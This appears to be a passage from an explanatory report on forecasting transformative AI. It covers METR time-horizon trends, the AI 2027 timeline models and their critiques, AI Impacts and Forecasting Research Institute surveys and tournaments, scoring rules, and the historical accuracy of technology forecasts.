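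Naam argues from such figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. The evidence for a gap is strong, and METR itself had said that models do worse on messier tasks and that horizons would differ widely between fields. It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing, because success on both lengths of task at least doubled in seven months and the figures come from one company's estimates of its own work.

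METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the researchers added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. The article gives the doubling time on the earlier chart as four months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 16 to 167 hours in 13 to 14 months. But the models did poorly on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, whose doubts about AI risk estimates came up earlier,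 welcomed the new kinds of test and was not surprised by the results.

### From a trend to a date in *AI 2027*

To get a date for transformative AI from even a perfect chart of time horizons, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon is long enough and what happens after a model reaches it. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors made both judgments in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. In their scenario, AI takes over the coding at a leading company early in 2027, speeds up AI research, and becomes superintelligent within the year.

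Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the same team called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". One of the models behind the story calculated how long the trend would take to get from METR's current horizon to a target, the horizon at which an AI could replace a company's best programmers, allowing for AI speeding up the research along the way. Repeating the calculation many times with different values for each input produced a range of dates.

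The most disputed input was the shape of the curve. In many of the runs growth was "superexponential", with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 5 months, then all the doublings that will ever happen take

5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

On the superexponential curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. A horizon that starts at 15 minutes would reach 10,000 hours, or about five years of work, in 40 months on this curve, compared with 76 months at a constant 5 months per doubling. Reaching a target a thousand times longer would take less than 7 more months on the superexponential curve, but another 50 at the constant rate.

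titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objects that such a curve largely determines its own answer. Someone could change the starting horizon or the target enormously and still get a date within a few years. The pseudonymous critic wanted a model to have either a strong theoretical justification or a good fit to past data before anyone made decisions with it, and found neither here. Lifland released an improved version in June 2025, but titotal thought that most of the objections still applied.

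The forecast of superexponential growth also had theoretical arguments behind it. An AI that is as good as a skilled human at tasks of every length has, by definition, no upper limit to its horizon, so if such an AI will ever exist, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. The other argument was that going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one hour to two. These are fair reasons to expect some acceleration eventually, but they don't establish when it will begin, or why each doubling should take 10% less time than the last rather than 2%. METR's data up to March 2025 showed no sign of acceleration. The faster growth since 2024 is consistent with either a superexponential curve or a single increase in speed when companies adopted reinforcement learning.

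Readers also argued about whether a flawed model is better than none. Lifland considered his model the least bad available and said that publishing it let people like titotal find its faults. *The practical value of flawed models* takes a similar view, although its author had tried the model and set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that titotal asked for too close a match with past data. Others cited the economist Paul Samuelson's repeated predictions that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one as a case where a formal model was worse than none. Both arguments have some merit. Publishing the calculation let critics see which assumption mattered most, but many readers saw only a predicted date supported by equations.

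The date came from judgement as well as the equations. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's own median when they began writing. The models therefore served partly to explain and test a view Kokotajlo already held. Judgement also influenced later forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of the team's impression of Claude Opus 4.6. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers.

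### How *AI 2027* has fared so far

The AI 2027 story contains many predictions for dates before 2027, so its authors could check some of them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the predicted numbers for 2025 with actual results and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. In July 2026, they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75% as more data came in.

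The score depends on the averaging method. When the forecasters grouped their predictions by category, they got between 58% and 66%, but when they counted each prediction separately, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They preferred the lower, less flattering figures. At 65% of the predicted pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further. Progress at 65% to 75% of the predicted pace in the first year means the forecast has done better than many sceptics expected, though this tests only its early and least dramatic part.

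By August 2026 the team had lost some confidence in its main method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that using time horizons to predict automated coding had "huge weaknesses". They did not know how long a time horizon automated coding would require, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed strongly about how superexponential the trend would become, which could change the forecast date a great deal. The team now preferred to extend the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and also used revenue. Its forecast dates moved only slightly earlier.

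Less than three months later the forecast dates moved a great deal. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which put Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

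The team responded with several new calculations, this time using a "superhuman AI researcher" as the milestone. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best researchers and no AI.

| What they extended or adjusted | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI models' judgement about which research to pursue, at the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
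| The speed-up that staff say they get from AI | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The extra speed-up that comes with each point on an index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| Their August model, keeping only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the authors now expected this milestone in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. The median dates that expert panels give for AGI are decades later.

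The rows in the table agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Most of them rely on reports from Anthropic and its staff or on METR's estimate, so an error in either would affect several rows. METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic exercised its right to remove confidential material. METR added that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. At the bottom of METR's range, a total speed-up of 1.3 with 80% of the increase due to AI means a speed-up from AI of only about 1.2, which would be far weaker support for a date in 2027. Lifland and colleagues said they had written quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to overturn their main conclusions. They had several ideas about why the August model had been wrong, but no firm explanation.

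In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (TheZvi) agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought some people were overreacting to one report after failing to respond earlier to what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. He also noted that when growth is exponential, a small difference in acceleration can move the date by a lot.

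## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Forecasters who extend a trend still have to judge how long it will last and what it will lead to. Researchers can also ask people directly, without a model, when something will happen or how likely it is. They use surveys, where many experts answer the same questions once, and tournaments, where participants debate, revise their answers and earn rewards for accuracy.

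### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to the group's *FAQ* on its methods, staff write to every author they can reach from leading publication venues (two at first, six since 2023), pay respondents, and don't mention risk in the invitation.

AI Impacts published its 2024 survey results only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses (10%), and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The main question was when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

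| Survey | Respondents | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

In eight years, the expected wait for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people fell from 45 years to 18. But when AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. The gap is puzzling because machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, and AI Impacts doesn't know why it is so large. People can therefore quote the same survey to support either an early date or a late one.

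The wording problem dates from the first survey in the series. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports that survey, describes three ways of asking: directly, through occupations, and through recent progress. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical since then, so changes over time are easier to trust than any single date. Between the last two surveys, the forecast dates for both tasks and occupations moved earlier.

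Analysts have to process survey answers to get even a single date. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2035. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

AI Impacts also asks three versions of a question about the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2024 the median answer to the general version was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. AI Impacts doesn't know how much of this probability respondents assign to literal extinction, and thinks it may be a small part.

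Individual estimates of existential risk from AI have ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The same study asked 241 language models, and their median answer was also 10%, with most answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement adds little support for the 10% figure, because the models probably learned from much of the same writing as the people surveyed, and from reports of the surveys.

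### Who answers, and in what format

Critics suspect that worried researchers are more likely to respond. The 51% who gave at least 10% amount to about 760 people, or under 4% of those invited, so the result depends on whether the others hold similar views. AI Impacts has some evidence that they do. In 2023, respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as respondents overall. People who had studied in Asia responded less often than others but gave higher risks, so their lower response rate would have reduced the result. A higher response rate among worried researchers therefore probably doesn't explain the median. Researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less, are probably underrepresented.

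The format of the question may matter more. AI Impacts discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which respondents first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". They gave probabilities of extinction almost a million times lower than those from people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who means 0.0001% would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a good reason to doubt that respondents rounded up tiny numbers, though many may have had no settled number in mind before being asked.

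### How to score a probability

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make her forecasts useful. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

The Brier score measures both calibration and how well someone separates likely events from unlikely ones. For a single forecast p it is

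(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The person who always says 30% averages 0.21. Suppose a second forecaster says 50% on half the days and 10% on the other half, and is also perfectly calibrated. Her average is 0.17.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise.

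| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | minus infinity |

Under both scoring rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes that an event is 80% likely expects a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 if she says so, and 0.20 if she says either 60% or 100%. The logarithmic score punishes false certainty much more harshly, because a forecaster who gives 100% to an event that doesn't happen receives an infinite penalty, which no number of good forecasts can offset.

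### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding measured record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-term geopolitical questions. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

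The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay people for forecasts about 2100, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. One worry is that a forecaster who believes 5% but expects the others to say 1% earns more by writing 1%. The method's defenders answer that she has no better way to predict careful forecasters' answers than to think carefully herself. In tests on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

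Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the defence works for AI risk. The defence assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, which may be false where there is little evidence to find. Forecasters in a later tournament could also predict one another more easily by starting from the published medians of the first.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 10% in the AI Impacts survey, because that survey's question also covers disempowerment and two of its three versions set no deadline.

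Months of debate barely narrowed the gap, and the tournament's report says that few minds changed, even among the most active participants and with money on offer for persuading others. In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Participants looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Much of the disagreement came from general differences in worldview that had little to do with AI.

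### How accurate the tournament was

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results: scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

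| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the MATH test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on the MMLU test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on the QuALITY test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% gets a logarithmic score of −3.8, and the experts' forecast of 8.6% gets −2.5. Both scores are poor, but the superforecasters' is clearly worse. Both groups' forecasts were too low on this question, but they expected too much of green technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

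Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters couldn't beat simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

The organisers had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. They found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on those questions and their estimates of the long-term risks. The superforecasters' errors in forecasting AI test results are therefore not enough evidence to dismiss their 0.38% estimate. But the superforecasters did worse than the AI experts on AI questions, which weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who uses such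 numbers at all should prefer superforecasters' to AI experts'.

More recent forecasts had similar errors. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compares predictions with 18 months of AI progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He counts his own March 2025 forecasts among those that were too slow.

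### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its April and May 2026 questions used a demanding definition of AGI. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

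The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

People who quote 2050 often leave out the "if". Combining the two medians, which is only a rough method, gives a chance by 2050 of

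0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

To reach 50% overall, the conditional probability has to be 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, which falls around 2057.

Panellists were also forecasting what other panellists would say, and such answers are easy to misreport. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had earlier presented answers of this kind as plain probabilities. After criticism from titotal and others, the institute corrected the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to see a match with a "rapid" scenario by 2030. That is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress. If everyone is sure that exactly 23% of a panel will say yes, the chance that a majority will say yes is zero.

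One of the panel's near-term forecasts may also prove too low. In late April, the best AI models could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success on METR's test, and the median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours.

### Can anyone check a forecast of extinction?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a good track record, and that none of these is available for forecasts of extinction from AI.

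Forecasters have proposed several reference classes, including the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, none of these helps to estimate whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They think theory doesn't help either, because estimates based on the brain's computation, such as Cotra's, rest on weak assumptions and only address when someone could build such a system. One explanation that tournament participants gave for their forecasts was that AI might cool the planet to make computers run better and accidentally kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they think anyone could do it equally well.

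Suppose forecaster F knows the true probability of every event. Forecaster G does too, but never says less than 1%, so G overstates every risk rarer than that. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that their track records would need to include about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

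F and G differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which make up 1% of the total. Even on these events, F's expected logarithmic score is better by only around 0.01, so its advantage averaged over all events is around 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The variance of a single score is about 0.1, so chance typically shifts the average score over N forecasts by about √(0.1/N). With a million forecasts, this shift is about 0.0003, three times F's advantage. With a hundred million, it falls to about 0.00003, and the advantage starts to be detectable.

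However, this calculation assumes that F and G forecast different events, so that each has separate luck. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99% of them and the luck there would cancel. A more exact calculation puts F's advantage at 0.000025 per question and the standard deviation of the difference at about 0.005. The number of questions needed is then

(1.645 × 0.005 / 0.000025)² ≈ 108,000

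where 1.645 is the number of standard errors that gives 95% confidence. Only about 1,000 of the questions would need to concern events rarer than 1%.

Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, she has probably overestimated them, because if she were right, the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the problem when they call such overestimates undetectable. A tournament with enough rare events could identify a forecaster who habitually exaggerates them, though it could not show that her habits carry over to AI, which is the reference class problem again.

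Narayanan and Kapoor also give three reasons to expect overestimates. Belief in AI's power draws people to AI research, the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, and the logarithmic score pushes uncertain forecasters towards the high end of their range. For example, a forecaster might think it equally likely that the true risk is 0.0001%, 0.01% or 3%. Her middle value is 0.01%, but her expected score is highest if she reports the mean, about 1%. This third objection is weaker than the other two, because expected-value calculations require the mean.

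### Replies

Hickman defends probabilities partly because they hold forecasters accountable, letting others track who predicts AI progress well. A 2.3% forecast for a gold medal by 2025 can be scored, while a claim that AI "may struggle with advanced mathematics for some time" is hard to prove wrong. Hickman also thinks that probabilities help policymakers identify the most important uncertainties, and would use them alongside scenario planning. This defence is strong for questions that resolve within a few years. Extending it to extinction would require evidence that people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones, and the tournament has produced none so far.

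Another reply, from AI Impacts, is that policy decisions are already bets on the future, and that the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever has to decide. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. A government that rejects it purely on cost is acting as if the chance of catastrophe were below 1 in 100,000. If the measure had only a 1% chance of working, the same refusal would fit any probability below 1 in 1,000. Working out the highest risk consistent with a refusal therefore requires a guess about how likely the measure is to work.

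Narayanan and Kapoor would avoid the problem by choosing policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A commenter on their essay replied that without an estimate of the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

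Another commenter asked what the probability assumes about human action. The chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth may be close to zero because people would deflect it, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection. Astronomers can instead estimate the chance of impact if nobody intervenes. AI has no such natural baseline, since companies try to make their products controllable anyway. A policymaker therefore needs to know whether someone who gives 5% assumed great efforts at safety or hardly any.

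### Forecasts of capability

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores and economic effects. These events are neither unique nor very rare, and a forecaster who has predicted several correctly deserves some trust on the next. Their argument about rare events doesn't apply to questions such as whether AI will reach an 8-hour time horizon by 2030, where reasonable probability estimates are far from zero. The lack of a theory matters here too, but recent trends and quick feedback partly make up for it.

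Narayanan and Kapoor object that the questions in capability forecasts may not measure what people care about. In 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the number, but the question was about graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they thought passing exams was little evidence of whether AI could replace workers. LEAP's definition of AGI addresses much of this objection by requiring a system to do the work of nearly every office profession. That outcome is also harder to verify, so the institute relies on a vote of the panel.

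A forecast of AGI is therefore open to more doubt than a forecast of next year's test scores, but people can still check it. One tournament question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, and both groups will learn the answer within a few years. They can't confirm a forecast of extinction by 2100 in the same way, because they can only observe that extinction hasn't happened yet.

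## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

Researchers can test a forecasting method much as they test a treatment, by applying it to many questions and comparing its record with a simpler method's. Testing forecasts of ten or more years this way takes at least a decade, so most researchers have instead scored old predictions, whose makers seldom expected anyone to check them.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

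*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2019) describes a search for a track record of long-range forecasts. Muehlhauser worked for Open Philanthropy, which relied on such forecasts in its grantmaking, and he found little he could learn from. People usually argue for or against long-range forecasting by citing a few old predictions that now look prescient or foolish.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't define "reliable". Another predicted a central data storage facility with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet made that true, but the decade depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users. Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. A 1980 forecast predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million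 people in 2000, but the available sources gave figures for other years.

Few forecasters gave probabilities, and without them nobody can check calibration. Evaluators can also rarely tell how difficult the predictions were, because nobody recorded what an educated outsider or a simple trend line would have predicted at the time. Without that comparison, a success rate doesn't show forecasting skill, just as a recovery rate without a control group doesn't show that a treatment works.

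Muehlhauser tried to get better data by commissioning a follow-up study from the team that had produced an unusually transparent 2013 review of technology forecasts. For the new study, which Mullins completed in 2018, the team registered its plan in advance, collected long-range forecasts from old documents and looked up what had happened. It often had to guess what a forecaster had meant or what the true figure was. The 2013 review had concluded that long-term forecasts came true less often than random guesses would, but Muehlhauser found neither study's model of random guessing convincing. Nobody can say how often a random guess about "general immunization" by 2000 would be right, as they can for a coin toss.

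### Science fiction writers and futurists

Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes a simpler test. He wanted people who had thought about future technology but weren't famous for being right about it, and chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He commissioned Arb Research to search about a third of their nonfiction for predictions and score each one. Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead, and "difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

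| Author | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct, leaving out ambiguous | Same share for difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky called the overall record of Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein mediocre but not hopeless. Because their predictions were mostly casual guesses, he thought people should take today's far more careful forecasts of AI more seriously.

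These percentages are uncertain. Asimov's score would fall to 35% if his ambiguous predictions were counted as wrong and rise to 56% if they were counted as right. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average horizon of the same person's dated predictions. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years, and people were orbiting the Earth 12 years later. A reader of Karnofsky's article on LessWrong objected that Arb had marked this prediction wrong.

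The blogger Dan Luu was much harsher when he graded futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones. He found that 10% of Patrick Dixon's predictions had come true, 7% of Ray Kurzweil's and 3% of Michio Kaku's. Several other futurists had been too vague to score. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had scored the same list of Kurzweil's predictions at 86%. He counted 12 of the 147 as "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two, but without them his figure would still be 78%. Graders can differ so much over one list that readers can learn little from a success rate without seeing the individual judgements.

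Other assessments of Kurzweil fall in between. According to Karnofsky, about half of the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009 were at least weakly true. Among his predictions for 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. His 20-year predictions were therefore less accurate than his 10-year ones, mostly because he expected technology to advance faster than it did.

Luu thinks the futurists failed because they applied one big idea to every subject and never seriously examined their past mistakes. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and that within a decade the annual rise would be more than a year. Luu puts the actual annual rise at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, much of it from poorer countries catching up. The people he found more accurate, including the software engineer Steve Yegge and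 early Microsoft executives, knew their subjects in depth. But he picked them from memory because they had done well, so they are weak evidence that deep knowledge makes forecasts accurate. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, largely by betting against other people's bold claims.

Karnofsky and Muehlhauser also drew different lessons from *The Year 2000*, a book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. About 45% of its forecasts proved accurate. Muehlhauser read the book as expressing 90% to 95% confidence and judged Kahn and Wiener grossly overconfident. Karnofsky replied that people can be overconfident and still make interesting predictions that are reasonably likely to come true. This distinction matters because a 45% chance of a major upheaval would be reason enough to prepare for it. But Karnofsky's defence works only if the predictions were hard to make, and difficulty is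 what these studies measure worst.

### Early optimism about AI

Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy covers the history of expert predictions of human-level AI, which sceptics often argue have continued for seventy years and have always been wrong. Karnofsky, who then helped to run the organisation, quotes the findings in the article on the burden of proof. Muehlhauser thought that AI hype had peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers commonly exaggerate the hype in the best-known predictions. After about 1973, few experts seemed to discuss human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier failure. The next wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mostly about "expert systems", programs that companies hoped would be useful for narrow tasks.

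If Muehlhauser is right, there has been only one period of mistaken optimism about human-level AI, which is too few to estimate an error rate. Karnofsky concludes that this history doesn't impose a massive burden of proof on careful forecasts today. That seems fair, though the optimists of the 1960s were specialists and were still wrong by decades. Muehlhauser couldn't say with confidence that he would have recognized their mistake, but he guesses that he would have found the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism persuasive at the time.

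Davidson's prior already falls with every year that researchers fail to build AGI. A forecaster who starts from that prior and then lowers the probability further because AI has always disappointed is partly counting the same evidence twice.

### Political forecasts over 25 years

Unlike Muehlhauser, the psychologist Philip Tetlock had a set of old forecasts with precise questions and stated probabilities. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. One set of questions asked how likely each listed country was to declare that it had nuclear weapons and prove it with a test. Another set was about changes to national borders.

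The researchers chose these subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Such changes happen slowly, have known causes, and occur in between 5% and 25% of cases over 25 years. Asking who will be president in 25 years would have been too hard, and asking whether Iceland will build a nuclear bomb would have been too easy.

A follow-up commentary, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measured accuracy by how well forecasters distinguished countries that acquired nuclear weapons from countries that didn't. The score is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen country that acquired them than to a randomly chosen country that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

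| Forecasts | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, but at very different rates for different subjects. The specialists' 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons were better than anyone's 5-year forecasts about borders. The political scientist Daniel Treisman attributes the difference to how regular the causes are. A country needs certain technology and certain motives to build a bomb, and a specialist can check for both, whereas borders change for many unrelated reasons.

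The specialists and the generalists predicted about the same number of new nuclear powers. Their average 25-year probabilities for the 23 places on the list add up to 3.8 for the specialists and 4.0 for the generalists, and the actual number was three. The specialists were better at identifying which countries would go nuclear. They gave India, Pakistan and North Korea probabilities between 71% and 75%, while the generalists gave them between 51% and 54%.

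Three countries are a small basis for a claim about foresight. India and Pakistan also held their tests in 1998, so for people who answered in 1997, the "25-year" forecast was partly a forecast about the following year. Tetlock and colleagues list further weaknesses, including small samples, a flawed probability scale and little time for forecasters to think. The specialists had given Iran a 52% chance of building a bomb, and the team accepts that their advantage would have vanished if Iran had built one and its neighbours had followed. The study refutes the claim that nobody can foresee anything political 25 years ahead, but it doesn't provide an error rate that could be applied to other subjects.

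People also tend to underestimate how quickly a small annual risk adds up over long periods. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

### Forecasting costs from past data

Forecast errors have been measured best for technology costs. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected cost records for products as varied as transistors, polyester, solar panels and Japanese beer. For every possible starting year, they used only the six years of data up to that point to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, assuming that the average yearly change would continue. This procedure, called hindcasting, produced 6,391 forecasts, which they compared with the actual costs.

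They worked with the logarithm of the cost, so that a steady percentage fall becomes a straight line. Each year the logarithm changes by a trend μ plus a random shock, whose standard deviation K measures how erratic the technology is. Suppose a forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead. She will be wrong for two reasons. Shocks keep arriving, and τ of them add τK² to the variance of her error. Her estimate of the trend is also off, with a variance of K²/m, and since she multiplies the trend by τ years, this adds τ²K²/m. Her typical error is therefore

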